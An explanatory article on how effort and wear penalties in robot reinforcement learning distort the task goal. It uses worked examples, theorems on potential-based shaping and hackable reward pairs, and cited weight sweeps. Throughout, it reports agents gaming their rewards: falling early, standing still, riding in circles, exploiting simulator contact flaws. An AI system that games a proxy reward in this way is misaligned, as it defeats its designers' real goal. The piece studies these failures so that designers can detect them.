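# How Penalties for Energy Use and Hardware Wear Distort the Main Goal in Reinforcement Learning

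## Why robots are penalised for effort, and how a penalty can change the goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical score. Engineers use it to train walking robots, usually in simulation first. Most score the robot on its walking and subtract points for effort, such as motor torque, power use or sudden movements. These penalties save battery power and reduce wear on the hardware. But they are part of the same score as the walking, and an agent can often reduce its effort by doing less of the job. Whether it does so depends on the size of the penalty, the physics of the robot and, less obviously, the rule that ends a training run.

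### States, actions and returns

The basic vocabulary is small, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, sets it out in standard form. The state is a complete description of the world at one moment. An observation is the part of it that the agent can sense. At each step the agent takes an action, the world changes, and a number comes back, the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, nowadays almost always a neural network. One run from a starting state to an ending is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Many training methods discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1:

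return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. To do this, most algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates the return that will follow from a given state, or from a given action in that state. The second kind is called a Q function.

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot*, Marot, Bi and colleagues (2026) replaced the feet of a Booster T1 humanoid with children's inline skates and trained it to skate. Its policy takes 74 numbers as input, mostly joint positions and velocities, and outputs 21 target joint positions, which a simpler controller converts into motor torques. Each step lasts a fiftieth of a second. With a discount factor of 0.995, a reward four seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Training took roughly three billion steps, or 1.9 years of simulated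 skating, which is enough practice for an agent to find most of the easy ways to earn reward.

### What the side terms charge for

In its simplest form a charge for effort is one subtraction:

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty

The task reward represents the main goal, such as moving at a commanded speed. The penalty is an auxiliary term, added for a secondary purpose, and its weight λ determines how much task reward training will give up to reduce it. Suppose perfect speed tracking earns 1 per step and the penalty counts watts. With λ = 0.001, using 100 watts subtracts 0.1 per step, so training will favour any gait that saves 100 watts and loses less than 0.1 in tracking reward.

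Real reward functions have many such terms. The skating robot's has 23, of which these nine give the flavour:

| Term | What it measures at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed tracking | 1 for an exact match with the command, falling towards 0 with the squared error | +5.0 |
| Turning rate tracking | The same, for rotation | +5.0 |
| Wheel spin | Agreement between body speed and wheel speed | +6.0 |
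| Survival | 1 for every step | +0.05 |
| Torques | Sum of squared joint torques | −0.0002 |
| Power | Sum of torque × joint velocity, where positive | −0.002 |
| Joint acceleration | Sum of squared joint accelerations | −0.0000002 |
| Action rate | Sum of squared changes in the action since the last step | −1.0 |
| Torque limits | Torque in excess of a soft limit | −2.0 |

The weights look very unequal, but they apply to quantities in different units, so a term's weight alone doesn't show how important it is. If ten joints each exert 30 newton-metres, the sum of squared torques is 9,000. Multiplied by the weight of 0.0002, that gives a penalty of 1.8 per step, more than a third of the maximum reward for forward tracking.

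Squared torque is a rough proxy for motor heat, because the current in an electric motor rises with torque and the heat rises with the square of the current. A robot holding a deep crouch therefore heats its motors without moving. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) accordingly calls the squared-torque term "stationary power". Some designers adjust the penalty for each joint. *Humanoid Parkour Learning* (Zhuang, Yao and Zhao, 2024) adds a torque penalty to protect the motors and divides each joint's torque by that joint's controller gain, so that strong and weak joints are penalised about equally.

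Mechanical power is torque times joint velocity. A joint that brakes a falling leg has negative power, so penalising a plain sum would reward the robot for it. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) took the absolute value instead, so that the policy could not collect positive reward from errors in the simulation of contacts. The skating robot's reward counts only positive power. Penalties on joint acceleration discourage abrupt limb motion, while the action-rate term acts one stage earlier and discourages jittery commands from the policy. Limit terms stay at zero until a joint nears the edge of its range. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (Niu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave its limit term a weight of −100, but the term applies to the waist joints only above 90 per cent of the motors' maximum torque.

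Designers commonly sort reward terms into groups. In *SignBot*, whose humanoid performs sign language, Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote the total reward as a weighted sum of task, penalty and regularisation terms. Task terms score the tracking of joints and body velocity. Penalty terms discourage bad events, such as falls and exceeded joint limits. Regularisation terms cover style, safe deployment and other preferences about how the robot moves. Which group a term belongs to is a matter of judgement. Zhuang and colleagues counted low energy use as a task reward, while Niu and colleagues put it under regularisation. A term's name can also mislead. The "energy" term in *SignBot* is squared joint velocity and leaves out torque, so a motionless robot straining against its own weight would incur no energy penalty.

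None of this sorting reaches the learning algorithm. In mjlab, a library for training robots in simulation, the *Rewards* documentation describes each term as having a name and a weight. A reward manager adds up the weighted terms, and the agent trains only on the total. It gets the same credit for saving a watt whether it walks more efficiently or doesn't walk at all.

### Three couplings between a penalty and task success

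Task success means whether the robot did the job, measured separately from the training reward. A coupling is a dependence between an auxiliary term and task success. It may work against the task or support it, and it may also arise only from when episodes end.

In an opposing coupling, success needs effort. Running takes more power than standing, for example, so a penalty on power partly penalises running. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) varied the weight on power loss and then commanded the simulated robot to run at 1.5 metres per second for five seconds. Higher weights reduced power use but made the robot follow the commanded speed less accurately. Weights of 3 to 4 cut power use by more than 30 per cent with a slightly larger speed error, and training failed at weights above 10. In the extreme case, the agent receives only penalties. *RLVP*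 (2026) presents a training method that combines a reward for the outcome with penalties on the steps towards it. In a test without the outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every repetition, since an agent can avoid every bad step by taking no steps.

An effort penalty can also support the main goal, because flailing both wastes energy and throws a robot off balance. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) rewarded a four-legged robot for moving forward and staying up, and penalised it for the mechanical power it used, without programming any gait. The robot learned to walk at a target speed of 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9 and bounce at 1.5. On real ground, it averaged 0.396, 0.914 and 1.714. Torque, foot slip and joint speed all fell without the separate penalties that earlier designers had used.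 The researchers called the energy-based reward critical for realistic gaits.

The reward weights help explain why the energy penalty did no harm. The reward subtracted 20 for each metre per second of speed error and added a bonus of 20 times the target speed, so a robot standing still scored exactly zero. A robot moving at the target speed received the full bonus less 0.04 per watt. At 0.9 metres per second, walking therefore scored higher than standing still unless the gait was extremely wasteful, using 450 watts or more. A much heavier energy penalty would have opposed the task, so the coupling between a penalty and the task depends on the penalty's weight and on the robot.

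The remaining coupling comes from how rewards add up over the length of an episode, rather than from any physical link between effort and falling. Simulators commonly end an episode when the robot falls, and *DeepMimic* (2018) describes the convention as giving the fallen character zero reward for the remaining time. This discourages falling only if continuing would have earned more than zero. A clumsy beginner might earn 0.2 per step for tracking but lose 0.5 in penalties, a net reward of −0.3. Its return would be −300 over a full episode of 1,000 steps, but only −3 if it fell at step 10. Since training raises the return, the robot would learn to fall.

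Robot engineers know this failure well. *AGILE* (2026), a workflow for training humanoids, describes its symptom as a mean episode length that collapses to near zero, and calls such an agent "suicidal". The quick remedy is a penalty for termination, which Niu and colleagues set at a weight of −200. This penalty needs tuning for each task, as *AGILE* warns, and can stop working as training goes on. In the invented example, a penalty of 200 would be too small, because ending early would score −203, which is still better than −300. *AGILE* recommends making termination neutral instead, by giving the agent the return its value function predicts, plus a fixed offset, when an episode ends. Errors in the prediction can then feed back into training.

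Another remedy is to reward the robot for every step it survives. *HuMBLE* (2026) uses a constant bonus of this kind to keep the total reward positive and discourage early endings. If the bonus is too large, however, survival becomes the main goal. In Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, a standard simulated test whose stated goal is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling, the default bonus is 5 per step, while forward motion adds 1.25 for each metre per second. The torque penalty is at most about 0.27 per step, even with all 17 joints at full force. An agent that stands for the whole 1,000 steps collects about 5,000. One that runs at 2 metres per second has to stay up for roughly 670 steps to match it, so a learner that still falls often can get more reward by standing.

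The timing of penalties can distort the goal even when the robot doesn't fall. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) rewarded a robot for being at a target when the episode ended and penalised it for effort throughout. Because discounting shrinks later penalties, the robot scored best by delaying its walk as long as it could, and the designers had to add a penalty for stalling.

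A subtler case comes from methods that treat a broken safety limit as a probability δ that the episode ends, and multiply the reward at that step by 1 − δ. This shrinks penalties as well as rewards. A penalty of 2 becomes 1 when δ is one half and approaches 0 as δ approaches 1, so the penalty for effort almost disappears during the worst violations. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that penalties therefore weaken when they are most needed, since the penalised quantities and the limited ones tend to rise together. The paper replaces every penalty with a bounded, non-negative reward for the desired behaviour.

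### Intended trade-offs and unnoticed changes of goal

A penalty can be worthwhile even if it reduces performance somewhat, because a designer may want a robot that runs a little slower but lasts much longer. In one successful example, *LoComposition* (2026) trained a quadruped repeatedly with different penalty weights on mechanical power and measured the energy it used to travel and the terrain it could cross. Higher weights reduced both, which the paper describes as the expected trade-off, and the robot learned to walk at every weight tested. The paper settled on a weight of 0.008, the highest that still preserved high traversability.

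A penalty distorts the goal when the policy that maximises the proxy objective, the quantity the agent trains on, is one the designer would not have chosen, and the designer does not know this. The same formula can also express a deliberate trade-off, if someone measured task success separately from the reward, saw how much the penalty's weight reduced it, and accepted the loss. The Solo12 experiment meets that standard for weights of 3 and 4. If its designers had looked only at total reward, or only at power, the same policies would have looked like a pure gain in efficiency.

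Reward alone cannot reveal a distorted policy, because such a policy scores highly. Marot and colleagues found an example that did not involve penalties. With wheels modelled as plain cylinders, their skater earned high reward by exploiting a flaw in the simulator's handling of contacts that gave it free propulsion. The problem showed up only in a second simulator, where its average speed error was 1.34 at commanded speeds of 1 to 2 metres per second, against 0.43 for the policy they deployed. Effort penalties warrant the same suspicion, and perhaps more, because a robot that has learned to do too little will look smooth, quiet and economical.

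Better scaling of the reward terms reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) starts from the common difficulty that a tiny energy weight does nothing, while a large one spoils speed tracking. The paper scales both the motion and energy terms to between 0 and 1 and calibrates the energy term to the commanded speed. With these changes, a weight of 1 worked in all its experiments. This spares designers much of the search for a weight, but they still have to decide how much tracking accuracy to give up for a given saving of energy. Developers of language models face the same kind of trade-off when they reward short answers.

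## What the mathematics says about adding a penalty

Write J(π) for the expected task return of a policy π, and F(π) for its expected wear, added up over an episode. Training with a wear penalty then looks for the policy with the highest value of

J(π) − λF(π)

Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, put the difficulty in one line: the policy that maximises this difference need not maximise J. A policy A that is best at the task loses to a policy B whenever

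λ × (F(A) − F(B)) > J(A) − J(B)

In words, B wins if the wear it saves, multiplied by the weight, exceeds the task return it gives up.

Raising the weight pushes the optimum in one direction only. Suppose A is best at a weight λ₁ and B is best at a larger weight λ₂. Then

J(A) − λ₁F(A) ≥ J(B) − λ₁F(B)

J(B) − λ₂F(B) ≥ J(A) − λ₂F(A)

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(F(A) − F(B)) ≥ 0, so B causes no more wear than A. The first line then shows that B earns no more task return than A. This assumes that training always finds the best policy. Real training often doesn't, and in that case a penalty may help. Mahankali and colleagues got more task reward on rough ground from ordinary training with an energy penalty than without one, and they suggest better exploration as one possible reason. Any such help comes from the learning process, because a heavier penalty never raises J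 among optimal policies.

A light penalty can reduce task return very little if the robot can adjust its behaviour smoothly. Suppose it can choose any speed v, with task return 2v − v² and wear v. Without a penalty, the best speed is 1, which gives a task return of 1. With a penalty weight of λ, the best speed falls to 1 − λ/2 and the task return to 1 − λ²/4. A weight of 0.2 therefore cuts wear by 10 per cent and task return by only 1 per cent. A weight of 1 cuts wear by 50 per cent and task return by 25 per cent, and at a weight of 2 the robot stops. A designer who has tried only light weights may conclude that reducing wear hardly affects task return.

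### Four gaits, and one that no weight selects

Where behaviours come in distinct kinds, as gaits do, the optimum jumps instead of sliding. Take a robot with four policies to choose from:

| Policy | Task return | Wear | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 2/3 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.67 | 4 | −2 |
| Jog | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 4.17 | 2.5 | −12.5 |
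| Run | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4.67 | 2 | −22 |

Running and walking tie when 10 − 8λ = 6 − 2λ, which gives λ = 2/3. Walking and standing tie when 6 − 2λ = 0, which gives λ = 3. Running is therefore best when λ is below 2/3, walking when it is between 2/3 and 3, and standing when it is above 3. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.6 doesn't change the best policy, but raising it further to 0.7 makes walking best and cuts the task return by 40 per cent. The best policy then stays the same until the weight reaches 3.

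Jogging is not the best gait at any value of λ, because it beats walking only when λ is below 1/2 and beats running only when λ is above 5/6. Yet no other gait in the table is better than jogging on both task return and wear. If the motors can tolerate 5 units of wear per episode, the designer wants jogging, since running exceeds that limit and walking earns 1.5 units less task return than jogging to avoid wear the motors can tolerate.

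Suppose the four gaits are plotted with wear on the horizontal axis and task return on the vertical axis. At wear 5, the straight segment from walking to running passes through a task return of 8, half a unit above jogging. Each weight sets the slope of a line, and the gait it selects is the first point that line touches when lowered from above. Because jogging lies below the segment, the line always touches walking or running before it reaches jogging, so no weight selects jogging, however finely the designer sweeps the weights. If jogging earned 8.5 instead of 7.5, it would lie above the segment, and every weight between 1/2 and 5/6 would select it.

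A robot could also achieve the points on the line from walking to running. If it tosses a coin before each episode to decide whether to walk or run, it averages a task return of 8 and wear of 5. Such averages work because return is linear in a policy's visit counts, the discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use this fact in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. The toss has to come once per episode. In the paper's hallway example, an agent that tosses once goes left or right and keeps going, while one that tosses at every step keeps changing direction.

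A designer who cares only about averages therefore loses nothing by missing the jog, because the coin-tossing robot does better at the same average wear. But half of its episodes cause 8 units of wear. Someone who needs every episode to stay within 5 has to impose that limit directly, because no penalty weight is equivalent to it. Putting the task strictly first does not help either. Mahankali and colleagues propose minimising energy only among the policies with the highest task return, and here that rule selects running, despite its wear.

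### A term that cannot change the optimum cannot save wear

A designer might hope for an added term that never changes which policy is best. Such terms exist, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out their form. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For each step from a state s to the next state s′, add to the reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

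where γ is the discount factor. The theorem is that the task with this added term has exactly the same optimal policies as the task without it.

The proof is short. Over an episode that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. If the end state has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀). A policy cannot influence the state it starts from, so the term shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking. If the end state's potential is not zero, it remains in the sum when the episode ends, and this result no longer holds in general.

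Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the formal version. The Bellman equation expresses the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides turns the equation for the original task into the equation for the modified one. The same shift applies to the values of all policies, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

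Klassen also shows what goes wrong without the potentials. A bicycle moves along a row of states towards a goal worth 100, with a reward of −1 for each step. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the rider can gain 1 from every round trip indefinitely. Giving the states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 subtracts 3 for every backward step, which changes the total for a round trip to −2. This failure occurred in practice in 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning cyclist for driving towards a goal without punishing it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

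However, the theorem also implies that a penalty that leaves the optimal policies unchanged cannot reduce the wear those policies cause.

If the state includes the wear so far, the potential is −λ times that wear, and there is no discounting, then each step subtracts λ times the wear it causes, as an ordinary penalty would. But the end state must have a potential of zero, so the last step adds the whole sum back. At λ = 1, a running robot loses 8 points along the way and recovers 8 at the finish. Because these amounts cancel, the penalty doesn't distort the task, but it also gives the robot no reason to be gentle with its motors.

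According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), potential-based terms are the only additive ones that preserve optimal policies whatever the dynamics of the environment, though an ordinary penalty may also do so in a particular environment. With a weight of 0.5, for example, running still scores highest of the four gaits, so the robot still causes 8 units of wear. A penalty can reduce energy use or wear without lowering the task return only where several policies tie for the highest task return. There, a light ordinary penalty selects the gentlest of them, while a potential-based term keeps the tie. Potential-based terms can still affect how fast an agent learns, which Jeon, Heim and colleagues studied experimentally in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*.

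### When the agent can end the episode

An ordinary penalty is never added back later in the episode, so a robot whose net reward is negative scores higher by falling early and ending the episode. At −0.2 per step, a full episode of 100 steps totals −20, while a fall at step 5 totals −1. A discount factor of 0.99 narrows the gap, with totals of −12.7 and −0.98, but falling early still scores higher.

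A penalty per step does no harm in a maze where the episode ends only at the goal. Klassen describes a grid world of this kind, in which a penalty of 1 per step makes the agent reach the goal sooner. A robot that can fall has a second way to end the episode and stop the penalties, and falling usually takes far fewer steps than reaching the goal.

A constant survival bonus can make the net reward per step positive. With a bonus of 0.3, the robot nets +0.1 per step, so it earns 10 points for surviving 100 steps and 0.5 for falling at step 5. If all episodes had the same length, the bonus would add the same amount to every policy's total and leave their ranking unchanged. It affects the ranking only because policies can change the episode length, which means it can also reward delay. Suppose that reaching a goal earns 10 points and ends the episode. At a net +0.1 per step, a robot that arrives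 at step 20 collects 12 points and one that arrives at step 100 collects 20. The best policy is therefore to wait near the goal and reach it at the last possible step.

Mahankali and colleagues built their bonus into the energy term, which amounts to λ × (200 − power), with power estimated in watts. Because λ also multiplies the bonus, the term always changes sign at 200 watts, and the designer need not retune the bonus when λ changes. Their power estimate includes a fixed 42 watts, so a robot that stands with almost no effort earns nearly 158λ per step for staying upright. The task reward must be large enough that moving earns more than that.

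The other common repair is clipping, which replaces a negative total reward for a step with zero. *Transformer Transformer* (Ha, Liu and Song, 2026), which designs robots for given motions, subtracts 0.00005 times the squared torque from a tracking reward of at most 1 and clips the result. The paper describes this as common practice to avoid negative rewards. *Synaptic Motor Adaptation* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2023) clips the sum of all its reward terms. It reports that clipping prevents the robot from finding "self-terminating solutions" but requires more careful tuning of the reward at the start.

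Tuning matters because clipping can remove the signal the robot learns from. After clipping, the robot that lost 0.2 per step gets zero whether it lasts 100 steps or 5, so the reward no longer favors falling but doesn't favor staying up either. If a beginner's steps all come out negative, the learning algorithm can't detect an improvement from −5 to −0.1. The penalty also stops having an effect when the robot performs badly. In the formula of Ha and colleagues, a squared torque of 6,000 cancels a tracking reward of 0.3, and any further torque adds no penalty.

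Clipping can even reverse the ranking of two policies. If one robot earns a steady 0.2 per step and another alternates between +0.6 and −0.6, their true totals over two steps are 0.4 and 0. Clipping negative rewards to zero changes the totals to 0.4 and 0.6, so training favours the erratic robot.

### Wear per step and wear per episode

Episode length can also determine whether wear is associated with success or failure. Suppose a robot succeeds at a task in 20 steps, with wear of 3 per step, and when it fails, it runs until the 100-step limit, with wear of 1 per step. Success then causes more wear per step, but failure causes more in total (100 versus 60).

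| Outcome | Steps | Wear per step | Wear per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Failure by running out of time | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Failure by falling | 10 | 3 | 30 |

In the first two rows, success causes three times as much wear per step but 40 units less over the whole episode. An engineer who looks only at the average per step may conclude that the penalty opposes the task. But training maximises the return, which is a sum over the episode, so without discounting the penalty gives success an advantage of 40λ.

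If the robot instead fails by falling at step 10, again with 3 units of wear per step, failure causes 30 units of wear and success causes 60. The penalty now favors failure by 30λ, although neither its formula nor its weight has changed. If some failures are falls and others run out of time, failed episodes cause the same average wear as successful ones when four in seven failures are falls. Success causes more wear than the average failure if the share of falls is higher, and less if it is lower. That share may well change during training, because an inexperienced robot falls more often, so a correlation between wear and success measured at one stage could have the wrong sign for the next.

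Discounting can also reverse which outcome the penalty favours, because it shrinks the wear from the late steps of a long failure more than the wear from the early steps of a quick success. At γ = 0.99, the discounted wear is 54.6 for success and 63.4 for running out of time, so the penalty still favours success. At γ = 0.98, the figures are 49.9 and 43.4, so it favours failure. The switch happens near γ = 0.985. Two teams with the same robot, reward terms and weights could therefore get opposite effects from the penalty if one used a discount factor of 0.98 and the other used 0.99.

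Even the right total describes only the behaviour the robot has shown so far. Suppose the robot discovers that it can lie down for all 100 steps, with 0.1 units of wear per step and 10 in total. If success earns 10 points and causes 60 units of wear, it scores 10 − 60λ, while lying down scores −10λ. Lying down therefore scores higher when λ is above 0.2. The designer could not have foreseen this from the earlier data, in which failures caused more wear than successes.

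### Hackable pairs of rewards

Several researchers have tried to define precisely when one reward can safely stand in for another. Skalse and colleagues start with two reward functions, with returns J₁ and J₂, and a set of policies in a given environment. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If there is no such reversal, the pair is unhackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this to say that when a change of policy raises one return, it never lowers the other.

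The definition can be tested on the four gaits, with task return as J₁ and the penalised score as J₂. The pair is unhackable up to a weight of 0.5. Running ranks first and standing last on both measures, and at exactly 0.5 walking and jogging tie on the penalised score, which the definition allows. Between 0.5 and 2/3, the pair is hackable because walking has the higher penalised score but jogging has the higher task return. Running is still the best policy in this range, so training would do no harm if it found the optimum. But training may stop short of the optimum, which is why Skalse and colleagues count every possible reversal.

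Their main theorem is that if the policy set contains all policies, including those that choose actions at random, then an unhackable pair must either rank all policies identically or include a reward that gives every policy the same return. For example, at a weight of 0.2 the four gaits keep their order, with a penalised score of 8.4 for running and 5.6 for walking. But a robot that runs in 63 per cent of episodes and stands in the rest has a task return of 6.3, better than walking's 6, and a penalised score of only 5.3, worse than walking's 5.6, so the two rankings disagree. The proof for ordinary policies, which choose each action from the current state alone, is harder and relies on the linearity in visit counts. The theorem implies that every positive weight on a wear penalty creates a hackable pair, unless wear is a straight-line function of task return or the penalised score is the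 same for every policy.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that restricting attention to near-optimal policies does not help. With a finite list of policies, however, unhackable pairs of reward functions can rank policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by requiring that the visit counts of the listed policies not all lie on one line. It also derives the main theorem more generally, from the slopes of the two returns. If some small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other, a reversal exists nearby. A robot can often make such a change by slowing down slightly.

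This definition is too strict to serve as a warning, because it would classify nearly every reward anyone has written as hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. One problem is that it treats mismatches in both directions alike. A behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward counts against the pair, even though an agent is unlikely to find it. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest ignoring reversals that reduce the true reward by less than some amount ε. With ε = 2, the swap of jogging and walking would be ignored because it lowers the true reward by 1.5, but the swap of running and walking would still count because it lowers it by 4.

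Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, narrow the definition in another way. They take the combined reward as the proxy and speak of hacking only if each of its best policies loses, on the true reward, to some policy that the proxy ranks lower. By this test the gait penalty is harmless below 2/3 and hacks the task above it. (They also prove that combination rules which treat all rewards alike can drive training towards whichever reward is easier to earn.)

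The designer cannot learn the true reward from either version. If a unit of wear does as much harm as a unit of task return does good, then λ = 1 is the correct weight, walking is the correct gait, and training a robot on task return alone distorts its goal.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, begin from how people come up with proxies in the first place. A designer imagines typical behaviour and picks a quantity that goes along with the goal in that behaviour. The formal version needs a base policy to represent typical behaviour. Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy. Over the states and actions that the base policy visits, each has a mean and a standard deviation σ. The proxy is r-correlated if

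average of [(R̃ − mean of R̃) / σ(R̃)] × [(R − mean of R) / σ(R)] = r, with r > 0

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes proxies that were poor from the start. It also sets the threshold for harm at the base policy's true reward, below which the designer would have done better to keep the base policy.

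A high correlation between the proxy and the true reward does little to protect against a heavy penalty. Suppose the base policy walks smoothly in 80 per cent of its steps, with task reward 1 and wear 1, and stumbles in the other 20 per cent, with task reward 0 and wear 3. The true reward is the task reward, and the proxy is the task reward minus λ × wear. Smooth steps score higher than stumbles on both, and there are only two kinds of step, so the correlation is exactly 1 for every positive λ. At λ = 1.5, the proxy gives a smooth step −0.5 and a stumble −4.5. Standing still, which the base policy never does, scores 0. An agent that optimises this perfectly correlated proxy will therefore stand still, and its average task reward will fall from 0.8 to 0.

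The correlation held for the steps the walker took, but optimisation moved the agent to other steps, where no one had measured it. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true reward was the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. The two correlate under ordinary driving, but the optimised cars blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. True reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

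Their simulation of diabetes treatment comes closer to a wear penalty. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises reducing the cost of insulin. Optimising the proxy lowered the true reward from −72,600 to −599,000. The optimised policy saved money, but the patient's blood glucose went far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound on how bad things can get. Measure the gains in proxy and true reward over the base policy in standard deviations under that policy. Then

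true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. It grows very large if the new policy spends much of its time on state-action pairs that the base policy rarely visits. If the base policy never visits those pairs, the bound does not apply.

Suppose the walker stands still in 1 per cent of its steps, walks smoothly in 79 per cent and stumbles in 20 per cent, again with λ = 1.5. The correlation drops only to 0.96. For a policy that always stands still, χ² is 99 and the proxy gain is 0.81. Under the bound, true reward can then fall by up to 1.99 standard deviations, and it actually falls by 1.94. The loss comes this close to the bound despite the high correlation because the new policy always stands still, which the old one did in only 1 per cent of its steps.

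The formula suggests training on the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy's states and actions. In the diabetes simulation, this raised the true reward to −47,600, well above the base policy's. The more common penalty compares only the actions the two policies choose in each state, and it gave a true reward of −74,800, no better than the base policy's. Giving slightly less insulin at each step changes each action only a little, but the shortfalls add up and eventually put the patient in a state that the base policy would hardly ever have produced.

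## Simulation experiments that vary the weight of an effort penalty

Simulation makes it easy to train the same robot many times and change only the penalty. A weight sweep tries several weights, while an ablation compares training with and without the penalty. Training starts from random numbers and can produce different behaviour each time, so careful experimenters repeat every setting with several random seeds. Most of the experiments below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. A weight from one experiment means little in another because units and task rewards differ.

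### Gradual losses

*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* used PPO to train a small four-legged robot with eight different weights for the penalty on its estimated power loss, which combines motor heating and joint friction. The table gives the full results of the test described earlier, at a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second.

| Weight on power loss | Power (W) | Speed error (m/s) | Body height (m) |
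|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 16.2 | 0.083 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 0.121 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 0.141 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 0.145 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 | 0.23 |
| Torque, joint speed and acceleration penalties instead | 15.5 | 0.122 | 0.27 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 1 cut power by 23 per cent, from 17.7 to 13.7 watts. The paper reports that speed error rose from 7.9 to 9.2 per cent, taking 1 metre per second as the base. As a share of the commanded 1.5 metres per second, it rose from 5.3 to 6.1 per cent. The rise is small on either measure, and smaller than the spread of the errors around each average, so saving the first few watts may not have made speed control any worse. Between weights 10 and 20, however, each watt saved added about eleven times as much speed error as between 0 and 1. A robot that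 can adjust its gait smoothly should behave this way.

In the last row, the robot trained with separate penalties for torque, joint speed and acceleration used more power and tracked its speed less accurately than the one trained at a weight of 1. The researchers also found a single power weight easier to tune than three weights in different units.

These figures are limited evidence because the researchers do not report how many training runs they did at each weight. They describe training as failing at weights above 10, although the policy trained at 20 still ran within 0.275 metres per second of the commanded velocity. They also increased the penalties gradually from zero during training, because the robot could otherwise learn to stand still. A penalty applied at full strength from the start might reduce performance on the main task much more.

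### Sudden losses

In other sweeps the robot drops the intended behaviour. Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (*Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, 2025) penalised the sum of absolute motor torques on ten simulated tasks. They used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience and encourages varied actions, and trained three seeds at each of the weights 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, plus a baseline. In one task, a dog with 38 motor commands had to learn to run. Weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 gave similar task returns, though the torques differed. At 0.1 the dog crawled instead of running, and its return was low.

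The same weight of 0.1 worked well when the dog only had to walk. For a simulated humanoid learning to sit, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 gave equally good results with equally little torque. A designer who tuned the weight on sitting would not have discovered the problem with running.

A policy can also work at some commanded speeds and fail at others. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* used PPO to train a simulated Unitree Go1, a commercial quadruped, with energy weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. At 1.5, the robot followed slower commands but stopped moving when the command exceeded 1.9 metres per second. At that weight, the energy term could add up to 1.5 to the reward at each step, more than the maximum of 1 for matching the commanded linear velocity.

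The results were worse for robot hands. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) added penalties for squared torque and mechanical power to four simulated two-handed tasks. They trained five seeds per task with PPO. The two weights were fixed at 0.01 and 0.02 times the scale of each task's reward, so this was an ablation at one setting.

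| Task | Success without the penalties | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| Catching a thrown object | 74% | 63% |
| Handing an object over | 83% | 78% |
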